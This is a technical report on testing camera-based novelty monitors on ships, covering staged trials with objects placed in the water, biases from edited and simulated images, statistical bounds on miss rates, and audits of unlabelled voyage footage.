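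The researchers had to find these overlaps by eye because the labels were incomplete. Some dining tables had labels only for the forks and food on them, and many people in the background had no label. A maritime team would also have to inspect its images, because an image of a floating container may also show a sailboat in the distance. The team can either discard such images or score each object separately.

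The benchmark's AUROC also excluded objects that the detector missed. In one part, a detector made no prediction in 59% of the images, so the AUROC covered only the other 41%. For the objects least like the training classes, the best method's AUROC was above 96%, but monitors of similar types identified only about 9% of the unknown objects on average. A ship's test set therefore needs an outline around every novel object, so that an object without a detection counts as a miss.

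### Models that have already seen the novelty

An object can be missing from the perception model's labels but present in the monitor's training data. The harbour monitor uses GPT-4o, which was almost certainly trained on pictures of shipping containers. The two best entries in this year's LaRS competition also started from networks pretrained on very large image collections. Withholding buoys from the last stage of training does not remove any buoy images from the earlier stages.

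This familiarity causes two different problems. First, if a dataset was built from public video, the pretrained model may have been trained on the test images themselves. The team can avoid this by recording its own images after the model's release. Second, the model may have been trained on other images of the same kind of object. The test is still fair in this case, because the monitor on the ship will have the same training and its success with containers will be real. But that success is little evidence of how well the monitor will detect kinds of objects that were absent from the model's training.

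If the pretrained model can answer in words, the team can separate the two cases by showing it a clear close-up of each test object and asking what the object is. If the monitor detects 90% of the objects the model can name and 50% of those it can't, the 50% figure is a better estimate of how often it will detect an unfamiliar object. The test set should include some objects that are hard to name, such as a home-made raft or a piece of a broken fish farm.

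### Missing labels and repeated objects

Annotators make many mistakes even in carefully made datasets. Žust and colleagues had a professional company label LaRS, then used their networks to help find and correct errors in 210 images. When they inspected every moving obstacle, they corrected about 3,600 more errors, or roughly one for every six obstacles in the final set. Such errors can affect scores as much as the choice of method. In this year's competition for thermal cameras, the third-placed team corrected inconsistent labels on wind turbines in the training images. Kiefer and colleagues report that this produced the largest score improvement of any single technique in the competition.

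In a novelty test, a few unlabeled novel objects among the ordinary images can make the threshold too high. Suppose a team sets the threshold so that the monitor flags ten of 100,000 ordinary images. If a container drifted unnoticed through ten of these images, they may have the highest scores. The threshold would then sit just below their scores and above those of every truly ordinary image, so the monitor would miss fainter containers. Before finalizing the threshold, the team should check the highest-scoring ordinary images, move any that show novel objects to the novel set, and report how many it moved.

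Repeated images of one object make a test set look larger than it is. This problem also occurs in road research, where the test sets are more mature. Shoeb and colleagues compared methods on two collections of real obstacles. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 images with 388 marked obstacles, but these show only 31 different objects. A version of LostAndFound has 1,043 images with 1,709 marked obstacles from only seven categories.

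Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the 388 marked obstacles. If the marks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 93%. If the monitor instead detects or misses each physical object in all of its images, and it detects 28 of the 31 objects, the interval runs from 74% to 98%. MODS probably has the same problem, because its sequences average 86 annotated images, one second apart, and a buoy that stays in view is marked again in each image. The team should give every physical object an identity number and count encounters, as in the definition of the missed-novelty rate.

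### Objects edited into real images

Editing lets a team put a container into any scene without going to sea. The harbour monitor was tested on ten such scenes. However, a monitor may react to the editing instead of the object. A pasted object can have a sharp edge, the wrong shadow, or less noise than the water around it. Software that generates the object may also change the rest of the image slightly.

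How much this matters depends on the monitor. A monitor that compares image features can react to a seam that people would not see. The harbour monitor compares one-sentence descriptions, which are unlikely to mention a seam. But editors tend to place an object where a viewer will notice it, so the description is more likely to include the object.

The first control is to edit in known objects with the same software. Suppose the monitor flags the following shares of images.

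| | Real images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Sailboat (known) | 2% | 20% |
| Container (novel) | 60% | 85% |

A team that tested only edited images of containers would report a true-positive rate of 85%. Editing raised the share of sailboats flagged from 2% to 20%, which suggests that it inflates the container rate too. Subtracting those 18 points from 85% would still give too high a rate, 67% instead of the true 60%. Editing can affect a container differently from a sailboat, for example by making the container stand out more from the water.

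The second control measures the effect of editing on the novel object itself. The team photographs a real container, photographs the same water without it, then edits the container into the empty scene at the same distance and in the same light. If editing makes no difference, the edited image should have the higher score in about half of the pairs. In 40 pairs, it would be higher in 30 or more by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The team should also compare the sizes of the scores, because a consistent difference may be too small to move any image across the threshold.

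A third control is to cut out a patch of empty water and paste it back in the same place. The scene then contains no new object, so any rise in the score comes from the editing.

### What road research shows about pasted objects

In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues excluded Fishyscapes Static, a well-known synthetic test set whose obstacles are pasted from unrelated datasets. Many methods train on pasted objects, so they may do well on such a test by recognising the pasting. The survey's scores therefore do not measure how results differ between pasted and real obstacles.

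The survey shows that training on pasted objects can help a method find real ones. Shoeb and colleagues compared one network with and without this training, using a simple score based on how evenly the network spreads its confidence over the known classes. The network is unusually strong, and the training slightly reduced its accuracy on known classes.

| | Without pasted objects in training | With pasted objects in training |
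|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, AUPR | 42.7% | 81.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, FPR95 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| LostAndFound, AUPR | 36.9% | 85.4% |
| LostAndFound, FPR95 | 14.9% | 1.2% |

These figures are based on pixel counts. The test obstacles were real, so the network must have learned more than how to recognise the seams around pasted objects. The result supports training on pasted objects, but it doesn't show that a score on pasted test objects predicts the score on real ones. Shoeb and colleagues also ask whether objects are still novel once a model has trained on similar ones. A ship monitor's test set should therefore exclude any kind of object that the designers pasted into the training images.

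The same method can also perform very differently on two sets of real obstacles. RbA, one of the best methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan, had an FPR95 of 0.08% there and 22.6% on LostAndFound. Another leading method's FPR95 rose from 0.2% to 100%. A difference in results between a real and an edited test set could come entirely from the scenes and objects, so the comparison needs matched pairs.

Ship researchers should not copy every rule from the road tests. Both road benchmarks discard detected regions smaller than 50 pixels to reduce noise. The 12-metre container in the earlier example, with half a metre showing, covers about 65 pixels at 556 metres and fewer than 50 at 650 metres. The road rule would therefore discard an early, correct detection of the container at 650 metres.

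### Simulated scenes

Every pixel in a simulated scene is artificial, so a monitor trained on real images may flag all of it. If the monitor flags 95% of simulated images with a container, the team also needs to know how often it flags simulated empty water. If it flagged 40% of those images, compared with 1% of real images of empty water, it would be reacting largely to the simulation. Simulated water without realistic glint and foam also makes a container easier to pick out than it would be at sea.

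Simulation is most useful for changing one thing at a time. A team can simulate the same container approaching the ship in waves of different heights and see how far away it is when the alarm starts. The team can also check that the merging and persistence rules work over a complete approach, which edited still images cannot show. The results can suggest which conditions to test with real objects, but the team should not count simulated approaches as real encounters.

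### A specification for a usable set

A team could use the following as a starting point for a ship that makes 12 knots and needs 90 seconds of warning.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Kinds of novel object | 15, about half of which resemble a known class |
| Separate encounters | 6 per kind, 90 in total, with different objects or on different days |
| Sizes | From a few pixels high at the deadline distance to large and obvious |
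| Ranges | Continuous video of each approach, from at least 1,000 metres until the ship has passed |
| Sea and light | Calm and rough water for every kind, with low sun in at least one encounter |
| Known objects | Boats and buoys of similar apparent size, in the same conditions |
| Ordinary footage | At least 28 hours at one image a second from the ship's own camera, searched for novel objects |
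| Edited and simulated images | Separate results, with matched real images |
| Sealed part | 10 of the 15 kinds (60 encounters), plus separate voyages of ordinary footage |

The 90 encounters should involve real objects. Few will turn up by chance, so the team will have to throw or moor most of them in the water. The team should also record the distance to the object at every image, because it can't otherwise check whether an alarm came in time.

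The sealed part is larger because the team will use it to calculate the miss rate it reports. If the monitor misses none of 60 independent encounters, its miss rate is below 5% at 95% confidence. If it misses two, the upper limit is about 10%. But if the monitor always succeeds or always fails on a given kind of object, the 60 encounters count as only ten, one per kind. Ten successes out of ten would show only that the miss rate is below 26% at the same confidence. With a fixed budget, adding new kinds is therefore better than adding encounters with the same kind.

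Sealing whole kinds of object also prevents the designers from adjusting the monitor to the test objects. Withholding only the labels does not prevent this. In this year's thermal competition, the organisers gave out 381 test images without labels, and the winning team used its own models to label them, then trained further on the results. Teams could also submit up to three sets of predictions a day for 11 weeks, which allowed more than 200 attempts to adjust a method to the same images.

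The organisers of another track, on matching buoys to a chart, kept the test images private and ran the submitted software themselves. Someone other than the designers of a ship's monitor likewise needs to hold the test images and run the final version on them once. If the designers then change the monitor because of the result, the next test needs new kinds of object to replace those they learned about.

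## Staged trials with real objects in the water

A ferry may sail for years without meeting a floating container, so a team that needs dozens of encounters has to stage them. The team puts unusual objects in the water, steers the ship past them and counts how many set off an alarm in time. Because it knows where every object is, it can also count every miss.

### The man-overboard precedent

The closest established precedent is the testing of man-overboard systems, which watch the sides of a ship and raise an alarm when someone falls. Most voyages have no such fall, so testers drop manikins. The International Organization for Standardization's *Ships and marine technology* (2020), known as ISO 21195, calls for tests in a controlled environment, followed by shipboard tests of the probability of detection and the false alarm rate. Yachting's *MARSS’ All-in-One Detection System* gives the limits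 as 95% detection and an average of no more than one false alarm a day.

The standard also says its results apply in waves up to 2.5 metres, without rain or snow, and at ship speeds up to 25 knots. The system must cover the whole edge of the ship, out to at least 8 metres, and detect people taller than 1.466 metres. All tests use a manikin of a specified size. ISO warns that a system may do worse in other conditions or with people of other sizes, and that it is "not currently possible to quantify that degradation". An operator reviews every alarm and records the cause of each false one. The manufacturer can run the tests itself if an accredited laboratory or a classification society (a body that surveys and certifies ships) approves them.

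The company MARSS announced in February 2026 that its MOBtronic system had passed the shipboard phase, which the company had hoped to complete by the end of 2023. COTS Journal's *MARSS completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection system* reprints the press release. Over more than 90 days on a ship in the Mediterranean, the system averaged 0.45 false alarms a day. Testers also made more than 100 launches at different positions, distances from the hull, fall speeds and times of day, and the system detected them all. These results come from MARSS, which says an independent classification body, which it does not name, witnessed the tests.

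Lloyd's Register, a classification society, certified a second company's system, Zelim's ZOE. In The Maritime Executive's *Zelim’s ZOE Becomes First Fully Certified Man-Overboard Detection System* (2026), Zelim reports a 97% detection rate and less than one false alarm a day over 90 days on a cruise ship in winter. Lloyd's Register confirms the certificate in the same announcement, but the performance figures come from Zelim.

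A man-overboard system looks for a known target, so its designers can train it on falling manikins before the test, whereas a novelty monitor has to react to objects that its designers left out. A person overboard is also close to the hull, and MARSS lists small radars as well as thermal cameras for its system. A 100% score on manikins is therefore no evidence that a camera monitor would notice a half-sunken raft 556 metres ahead. The team can still copy the procedure, especially the stated conditions, the outside witness, and the use of one long period at sea to measure both error rates.

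### What a perfect score supports

A perfect score does not prove a perfect system. If a monitor detects each object with probability p, independently of the others, it detects n out of n with probability p^n. At 95% confidence, the team can rule out any detection rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate it can't rule out satisfies

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

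| Objects detected | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 100 of 100 | 97% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

If a monitor detects all n objects in a trial, and n is at least 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Lowering that bound from 5% to 1% takes about five times as many objects, again with no misses.

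If MARSS's 100 launches were independent and represent the falls that the system will face, they support a detection rate of at least 97% with 95% confidence, which is above the required 95%. Zelim's measured rate of 97% is harder to interpret because its announcement doesn't give the number of launches. Three misses in 100 launches would support a rate of only 92.4% at the same confidence level. It would take about 336 launches, with ten misses, for a measured rate of 97% to support a true rate of 95%. A test plan should therefore state whether it requires only a measured rate above the limit or the stronger result, a true rate above the limit supported with 95% confidence.

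A plan that allows no misses will also reject many good monitors. A monitor with a true detection rate of 97% has only a 17% chance of detecting 59 out of 59 objects, and even one with a true rate of 99% has only a 55% chance. The team can allow for misses by staging more encounters. Detecting all but one of 93 objects, all but two of 124, or all but three of 153 also supports a 95% rate. A monitor with a true rate of 99% has about a 93% chance of passing the 153-encounter test. As with monitored hours, the team has to fix the number of encounters beforehand.

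The false alarm figure needs an interval too. An average of 0.45 a day over 90 days means about 41 false alarms, which gives a Poisson interval of 0.33 to 0.62 a day. COTS Journal lists birds, cleaning and ship operations as typical causes. These could produce clusters of alarms, which would make the true interval wider. An interval twice as wide would still end at about 0.8 a day, below the limit.

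The number of hours under way matters more. MARSS counts days of continuous operation, which may include time in port. If the ship was under way for half the period and all the false alarms occurred then, the rate would be 0.9 per day under way, with an interval from about 0.65 to 1.2. A team testing a novelty monitor can avoid this uncertainty by dividing the number of false alarms by the hours under way.

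### Choosing objects and mixing the conditions

The U.S. Coast Guard developed much of the method for open-water trials in 1978 and 1979, when it tested how well lookouts on ships, boats and aircraft could find small targets. In *Analysis of Visual Detection Performance for 16-Foot Boat and Life Raft Targets*, Edwards, Mazour and colleagues (1980) analysed 2,234 detection opportunities from four experiments, most of them in Block Island Sound, off the north-eastern United States. The lookouts were people who knew what they were looking for, but, as in a test of camera monitors, the organisers had to find out which targets the searchers had passed without seeing.

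Each object has to fit the team's written definition of a novel object and be safe for the ship to hit. A real half-submerged container could damage the hull, so the team might tow out a foam copy of the same size, colour and height above the water. The team should first photograph the copy beside a real container in harbour and compare the monitor's scores, because the monitor may react to the foam. Many of the objects should be low and dark, because lookouts in the Coast Guard experiments saw high-floating or brightly coloured targets from farther away.

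The team should test every kind of object under the same set of conditions, in shuffled order, so that no kind gets an easier test than another. Drawing every condition at random might leave one kind with no pass into a low sun. With ten kinds and six passes each, the set could be two passes with low sun ahead, two with the sun elsewhere, one under cloud and one at dusk. A computer then picks the side of the ship and a passing distance of 50 to 150 metres. An object that will pass 50 metres to one side is only about 5 degrees off the bow when it is 556 metres away, so it looks almost as it would on a collision course.

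Edwards and colleagues describe similar precautions. Each vessel searched once at high speed and once at low speed, and the organisers alternated the order between vessels. They nearly always changed the search pattern from one search to the next, and they rotated crews so that one good crew would not skew the results for a type of vessel.

They aimed for about six opportunities an hour, because more would have overloaded the lookouts. When searching for small boats, the surface vessels achieved fewer than three an hour, or 1.3 an hour counting travel to and from the area. A ship team will probably manage fewer still, because repeated passes of one container on the same afternoon are not independent encounters. At five encounters a day, 60 would take 12 days and 299 would take 60 days.

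Some passes should have no object, and others should have a known one, such as a buoy, or the operator will learn to expect something novel every time. The boat that places the objects can also reveal their presence, so it should leave before they come into view or wait in the same place on the empty passes.

### Keeping the schedule secret

A developer who knows that a raft lies ahead might skew the result by restarting a slow computer just before the pass or lowering the threshold for the day. The team should therefore lock the software version and threshold before the first launch, and someone outside the development team should keep the schedule.

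If the trial also measures how quickly operators take control, those who expect an object will respond faster than they would on an ordinary crossing. The Coast Guard crews received instructions 24 hours before each search, so their lookouts knew they were taking part in a test. Even so, the statistical model fitted by Edwards and colleagues predicts that, with the other conditions at their best, a cutter's chance of detecting a white boat passing one nautical mile (1.85 km) away falls from 94% to 87% after six hours of searching.

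Complete secrecy would be unsafe, so the captain has to know when a trial is in progress. A safety officer on board also needs the live position of every object and the authority to order a turn. That officer should sit apart from the operator. If the officer intervenes before the deadline, the team should record the pass as interrupted and repeat it later, because dropping it without a replacement could remove the hardest cases.

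### Knowing where everything was

The Coast Guard used a microwave ranging system to locate the targets and most of the searching craft. Its monitoring vessel towed the targets out each morning, anchored them and checked their positions again at the end of the day. The analysts discarded any target that had drifted, because they could no longer place it to within 0.1 nautical miles. For each sighting, an observer on board recorded the time, estimated distance and direction. The analysts compared these records with the reconstructed tracks to decide whether the lookout had seen a target or something else.

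An error of 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) is small when targets are visible from miles away, but it is a third of a 556-metre deadline. A satellite tracker on each object can reduce the error to a few metres and lets the object drift freely, as lost cargo does. The tracker should be out of sight, since the monitor might react to an aerial. The tracker's clock also has to match the camera's, because at 12 knots a five-second difference shifts the measured distance by 31 metres. On a long ship, the team has to correct for the distance between the ship's satellite antenna and the bow.

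The Coast Guard's rule for counting misses is less suitable for monitor trials. An undetected target counted as a miss only if it lay within 1.5 times the greatest passing distance at which that type of craft had detected a target that day. If the farthest detection on a hazy day was at 0.4 nautical miles, an unseen target at 0.7 would not have counted, although it might have on a clear day. The rule was reasonable for finding the limits of human sight, but in a trial of a ship's monitor it would shrink the test area whenever the monitor did badly. A zone based on the ship's warning time avoids this because its size does not depend on what the monitor detects.

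### Permits, recovery and bad weather

Rules on putting objects in the sea differ between countries, so the team should ask the coastal and port authorities early. They will probably want a warning sent to other ships, and the trial ship will receive it too. A warning that covers a wide area and the whole trial period, without individual positions, protects other traffic and keeps the schedule secret. Authorities may also require a light on each object after dark. A lit raft is much easier to spot than an unlit one, so night passes with unlit objects may need a closed area with a guard boat.

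The team has to recover every object it puts in the water. It should count the objects each evening and stop launching if one is missing. It also needs a written limit on wind and waves, above which the support boat can't recover objects safely.

Edwards and colleagues had almost no data from poor conditions, partly because the organisers would have cancelled searches to protect people and targets. After four experiments, they concluded that they were unlikely to collect much. Yet detection already fell steeply within the range of conditions they could test. For a white boat one nautical mile from a cutter's track, the model's predicted chance of detection drops from 94% to 41% when the wind rises from 5 to 20 knots and the swell from zero to 4 feet (1.2 metres). In a swell of about 3 feet or more, wave troughs can hide a low boat completely, and lookouts can mistake whitecaps for boats.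 Waves can also hide low objects from a camera, so a team that stages its trial on calm days should list rough water as untested.

### Detection at different distances

Search-and-rescue planners describe a searcher's performance with a lateral range curve. The lateral range is the distance between searcher and object when they are closest, if the searcher keeps to a straight track. For each lateral range, the curve gives the chance of detecting the object at some time during the pass. In the Coast Guard experiments, surface vessels detected 177 of 253 small boats within one nautical mile, or 70%. They detected about one in ten beyond three nautical miles and none beyond 5.3.

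The area under the curve, counting both sides of the track, is the sweep width:

W = ∫ p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the chance of detection at lateral range x. *The Theory of Search* (U.S. Coast Guard, 1996) describes W as the width of the strip a perfect detector would have to cover to find the same number of evenly scattered objects. The table below shows some of the sweep widths Edwards and colleagues calculated for cutters searching for 16-foot boats.

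| Conditions | White boat | Blue boat |
|---|---|---|
| Wind 5 knots, no swell, clear sky | 5.7 nautical miles | 4.9 nautical miles |
| Wind 10 knots, swell 2 feet, overcast | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Wind 20 knots, swell 4 feet, overcast | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The last two figures are uncertain by 0.3 either way, so the effect of colour in rough water is unclear. Weather has a much larger effect, making the sweep width six to ten times smaller in the worst conditions than in the best.

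Sweep width is a convenient summary for planning a search but a poor one for avoiding collisions. In this invented example, two monitors have the same sweep width.

| Lateral range, either side | Detected by monitor C | Detected by monitor D |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 m | 90% | 50% |
| 100–200 m | 70% | 50% |
| 200–300 m | 30% | 50% |
| 300–400 m | 10% | 50% |

For monitor C, the area on one side is 100 × (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 200 metres, so the sweep width is 400 metres. Monitor D has the same sweep width. But monitor C detects 90% of objects within 100 metres of the ship's track and monitor D detects 50%, which matters if those are the only objects the ship has to react to.

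A lateral range curve also doesn't show when each detection happened. A lookout who sees a boat as it passes alongside has found it, but an alarm from a ship's monitor at that point would be too late. The team therefore needs a second curve that shows how many alarms had started by the time the ship reached each distance from the object.

| Distance still to go | Passes with an alarm by then | Share |
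|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 12 | 20% |
| 800 m | 30 | 50% |
| 556 m | 51 | 85% |
| 300 m | 57 | 95% |
| Alongside | 58 | 97% |

At 12 knots with 90 seconds of warning, the alarm must sound before the object is within 556 metres, and the missed-novelty rate is 15%. Seven of the nine misses were late alarms, and the other two objects never triggered an alarm. If the passes are independent, 51 timely alarms in 60 passes support a detection rate of at least 75%. The owner can also use the table to estimate the benefit of slowing down. At about 6.5 knots the ship covers 300 metres in 90 seconds, and the alarm would have been in time on 95% of the passes, provided the ship still needs only 90 seconds of warning at that speed.

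Edwards and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of conditions into a probability of detection. They had data on 642 opportunities for surface vessels to detect small boats, which was enough to include seven conditions, among them lateral range, wind and time spent searching. A trial with 60 passes and nine misses can support one or two conditions at most.

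### Objects that nobody thought to test

The main objection to staged trials is that people can stage only what they can imagine. A monitor's designers may test it with the same objects they had in mind when they built it, such as containers, logs and rafts. A perfect score is then evidence only about those objects, and the binomial formula cannot extend it to others.

Asking outsiders to choose the objects answers part of the objection. Fishermen, lifeboat crews and salvage companies could each list things they have found adrift. Someone outside the development team would remove the kinds that appear on the label list, then draw ten of the rest at random. Suppose 60 kinds remain after the removal, and the monitor either always detects a kind or always misses it. If it detects all ten, up to 14 of the 60 could still be kinds it misses, at 95% confidence. This figure applies to the whole list,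 including the untested kinds, because the ten were drawn at random.

The list still contains only objects that someone has seen and remembered, so the result doesn't cover any other kinds, however many passes the ship makes. The team will also have to remove objects it can't obtain or recover, such as a dead whale or a large sheet of ice, and it should publish what it removed.

Results should also appear separately for each kind of object, because detection distance can vary greatly between them. C4ISRNET quotes the company Sentient on a demonstration for the Coast Guard, in which its camera system on a small drone detected a person in the water at 1.9 nautical miles, a life raft at 3.7 and a fast boat at 17.7. The maker chose these single results as highlights, but an average over the three objects would poorly describe any of them.

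Man-overboard testing has a similar gap, because ISO 21195 doesn't require a system to detect children. According to New Atlas' *New vision system trims terror man overboard*, Zelim commissioned tests on children separately from the certification. The company can therefore report a result for children apart from the 97%.

In the 60-pass example, six of the nine misses might come from one kind of object, a low grey raft that the monitor missed on all six passes. The overall detection rate of 85% would then combine 94% for the other nine kinds with zero for the raft. Six passes are enough to reveal a kind that the monitor nearly always misses, but too few to prove that it reliably detects a kind, since six detections out of six only support a detection rate of at least 61%.

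## Estimating misses in voyage footage nobody has labelled

Ordinary voyages may include objects that nobody thought to stage. If the ship's owner has kept the camera footage, the team can look for them afterwards. But 100 hours at one image a second is 360,000 images, nearly all of which show only water, shore and familiar boats. The team needs to estimate, without looking at every image, how many novel objects the monitor missed.

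### Why reviewing the alarms is not enough

Suppose the monitor flagged 1,000 of the 360,000 images, and reviewers find a novel object in 300 of the flagged images. Its precision is 30%. The share of novel images that it missed also depends on the other 359,000 images. If none of them shows a novel object, the monitor missed nothing. If 3,000 of them do, it missed 91%. The flagged images are the same in both cases, so reviewing them more carefully doesn't show how many novel images the monitor missed.

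A related problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when doctors check mainly the patients who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers found imply about 50 among all 400. By the same scaling, the 50 cancers found after abnormal scans imply about 67 among all 100. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

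A team that reviews every alarm but only a few quiet stretches of footage will undercount missed objects if it simply pools the results. It has to scale up the number of misses it finds in the quiet stretches to account for the quiet footage it didn't review.

### Drawing unflagged images at random

In the simplest audit, people check a random sample of the unflagged images for novel objects. If they check 2,000 of the 359,000 unflagged images, each represents about 180. Finding one image with a novel object therefore implies that the monitor missed about 180 such images, with a 95% interval from about 5 to about 1,000. Since the monitor flagged 300 images with novel objects, the estimated share missed is 38%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 77%.

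Even if the check found no misses, the binomial bound used for staged trials would still allow about 540 missed images. A single find can also change the estimate a great deal. In the cancer example, if one cancer had been found after normal scans instead of two, the estimated detection rate would rise from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% detection after correcting for verification bias. The study had checked 122 of its 435 participants and found no disease among those with a negative test, but one case in that group would have lowered the figure to 70%.

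Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a formula for the number of random images that a team needs to label:

labels = G × (1 − G) / (w² × ε)

Here G is the share of novel images that the monitor flags, w is the standard error the team will accept, and ε is the share of all images that are novel. If 480 of the 360,000 images are novel and the monitor flags 300 of them, a standard error of five percentage points requires about 70,000 labels. Reviewing all the flagged images and sampling the rest reduces this to roughly 40,000. At five seconds an image, labelling that many would take about 56 hours, compared with less than three hours for 2,000 images. If novel images were ten times rarer, the formula would give 700,000 labels, nearly twice the number of images.

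### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

The team can make better use of its 2,000 labels if it has some idea where the misses are. Many missed objects probably score just below the threshold, so the team can sample more images there. It can then correct for the imbalance by weighting each image by one divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose 19,000 unflagged images score just below the threshold and the other 340,000 score lower. The team draws 1,000 from each group, so each sampled image has a weight of 19 in the upper group and 340 in the lower. If reviewers find nine novel images in the upper group and none in the lower, the estimate is 9 × 19, or about 170 missed images. The 95% interval for the upper group runs from about 80 to 320, much narrower than the 5 to 1,000 from the random sample.

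That interval leaves out the lower group, however. The team found no misses in 1,000 of those images, but there could still be about 1,000 among the 340,000. The team can therefore say that the monitor missed at least about 80 images, but it can quote 320 as the upper limit only if it has another reason to think that low-scoring misses are rare.

Some monitors give missed objects very low scores, as the harbour monitor does when its description of an image leaves out the container. Suppose such containers appear in 200 of the low-scoring images. The 1,000 images drawn from the lower group would have a 56% chance of including none of them, compared with 33% for the purely random sample of 2,000. If the team draws one, its estimate rises from 170 to about 510. The weighted estimate is correct on average over many audits, but a single audit's estimate will often be well below the true number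 and occasionally far above it.

Marchant and Rubinstein's method starts from the scores of the system under test and chooses items to label in small batches. After each batch is labelled, it re-estimates where the rare items are and draws the next batch accordingly. The researchers tried it on seven datasets, including one of product listings in which about one pair in 1,000 described the same product. On that dataset, the mean squared error of the estimated F1 score was at least ten times larger with random sampling than with methods that favoured informative items. On a dataset with equal numbers of both classes, random sampling was competitive. None of the datasets contained images, so the size of the gain may differ for ship-camera footage.

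The mathematical guarantee requires every item that could affect the result to have some chance of selection. If a team never samples images scoring below 0.10, its estimate cannot account for the containers in them. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing in some purely random draws if the team wants to reuse the labels for other measures. Random draws also limit the weights. An image can count for at most twice its weight in a fully random sample if half of the draws are random, and at most ten times if a tenth are.

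### From missed images to missed encounters

The 180 missed images could show 180 objects or one container in view for three minutes. The monitor may also have flagged that container in other images and raised an alarm in time, in which case it didn't miss the encounter. Reviewers therefore need to watch the footage around each novel image they find, from the object's first appearance until the ship has passed it, and check whether an alarm came before the deadline.

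Objects that stay in view longer are more likely to turn up in the sample, so finding one counts for fewer missed encounters. Each image in the random sample represents about 180 images. If a sampled image shows a container that was visible in 120 unflagged images, any of which could have led reviewers to it, the find counts as 180 / 120, or 1.5 missed encounters. An object visible in only 20 unflagged images counts as nine.

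Watching the surrounding footage also makes the labels more reliable. A container two pixels high at 556 metres is hard to see in a still image, but reviewers may spot it at 100 metres and trace it back through earlier frames. They still can't count an object that the camera never showed clearly, so an audit of the camera's own footage tends to underestimate the miss rate, however many images the team labels.

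### Comparing the monitor with a second observer

Radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), a thermal camera or a human lookout can reveal objects that the monitor missed. Suppose that over a long period the monitor raises timely alarms for 40 novel objects, a lookout finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The lookout's 30 objects serve as a test of the monitor, which found 24 of them, or 80%. If the monitor found 80% of all the novel objects, its 40 are 80% of the total:

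total = 40 / (24/30) = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The monitor missed about ten of the 50, or 20%. Six of those are on the lookout's list, and the other four are objects that neither the monitor nor the lookout found. With only 30 test objects, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 8% to 39%.

Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they first used it on animals they trapped, marked and released. *Introduction to Mark-Recapture Distance Sampling (MRDS)* (2024), a set of teaching slides, applies it to surveys in which two teams watch for animals from the same ship or aircraft. Each animal that one team sees is a trial of whether the other team sees it too.

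In the test of the thermal whale detector on the *Polarstern*, the detector found 45 groups of whales while human observers were on watch, and the observers logged 26 that the researchers could compare with its results. Both found 24. Zitterbart and colleagues did not estimate the total, but the formula gives 45 × 26 / 24, or about 49 groups. On this estimate, the detector found 92% of the groups and the observers found 53%. One of the two whales that only the observers saw had surfaced right in front of the ship, probably too close for the thermal camera to have it in view.

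The calculation works only if the observers are isolated from each other. If hearing the monitor's alarms helps the lookout find ten more of the objects the monitor detected, the counts become 40, 40 and 34, and the monitor's miss rate appears to be 15% instead of 20%. The lookout should not be able to hear the alarms or see the monitor's display.

The team also has to recognise when both observers have found the same object. If it fails to match four of the 24 shared objects, the monitor appears to have found only 20 of the lookout's 30, and its estimated miss rate rises to 33%. The whale researchers counted sightings within ten minutes of each other as the same encounter. That window would be too long for containers, since a ship at 12 knots covers 3.7 kilometres in ten minutes. The teaching slides recommend recording times and positions as precisely as possible and noting how confident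 the observers are in each match.

False detections by the second observer also make the monitor's miss rate look higher than it is. If three of the six objects that only the lookout reported were really gulls, the monitor found 24 of 27 novel objects and missed 11%. Radar needs particular care because an echo doesn't show what kind of object caused it. Reviewers can use the echo's time and bearing to find the object in the camera footage. If they see nothing there, the case is unresolved.

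### Objects that both observers miss

The formula is reliable only if the objects the lookout finds are no easier for the monitor to detect than any others. This is often untrue at sea, because a low object among waves is hard for both to see. Suppose 30 more objects had drifted past in the wave troughs, unseen by either. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, so the formula would still give a miss rate of 20%, but the monitor would have missed 40 of 80 objects, or 50%.

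The estimate is also too favourable when some objects are harder to see than others, even if none is completely hidden. In an example from the teaching slides, each team has a 90% chance of seeing each of 1,000 large animals and a 10% chance of seeing each of 1,000 small ones. Each team sees about 1,000 animals, and both see the same 820. The estimated detection rate is 82% and the estimated total is 1,220, although the true figures are 50% and 2,000. *Visibility bias in aerial survey* (Laake, Dawson and Hone, 2008) reports the same tendency in counts from aircraft, where capture-recapture totals are usually too low.

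Calculating each group separately removes the error in this example, giving 90% for large animals, 10% for small ones and a total of 2,000. A ship team could also separate high objects from low ones and calm water from rough. But dividing 30 test objects among these four groups leaves seven or eight in each, and a group in which neither observer found anything gives no estimate.

Dividing the data by the wrong feature may improve the estimate very little. In a simulation in the slides, there were 2,000 animals and the simple formula gave 1,334. Splitting the animals into five distance bands raised the estimate only to 1,358. Animals also differed in how visible they were, and a model that included both visibility and distance gave 1,917. Another model gave 1,983 without using visibility. It used the second team's sightings only for animals near the track, and used the number of animals seen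 in each band to estimate how detection falls with distance. This assumes that animals are evenly spread on both sides of the track. Neither model would help with objects that are invisible even at close range.

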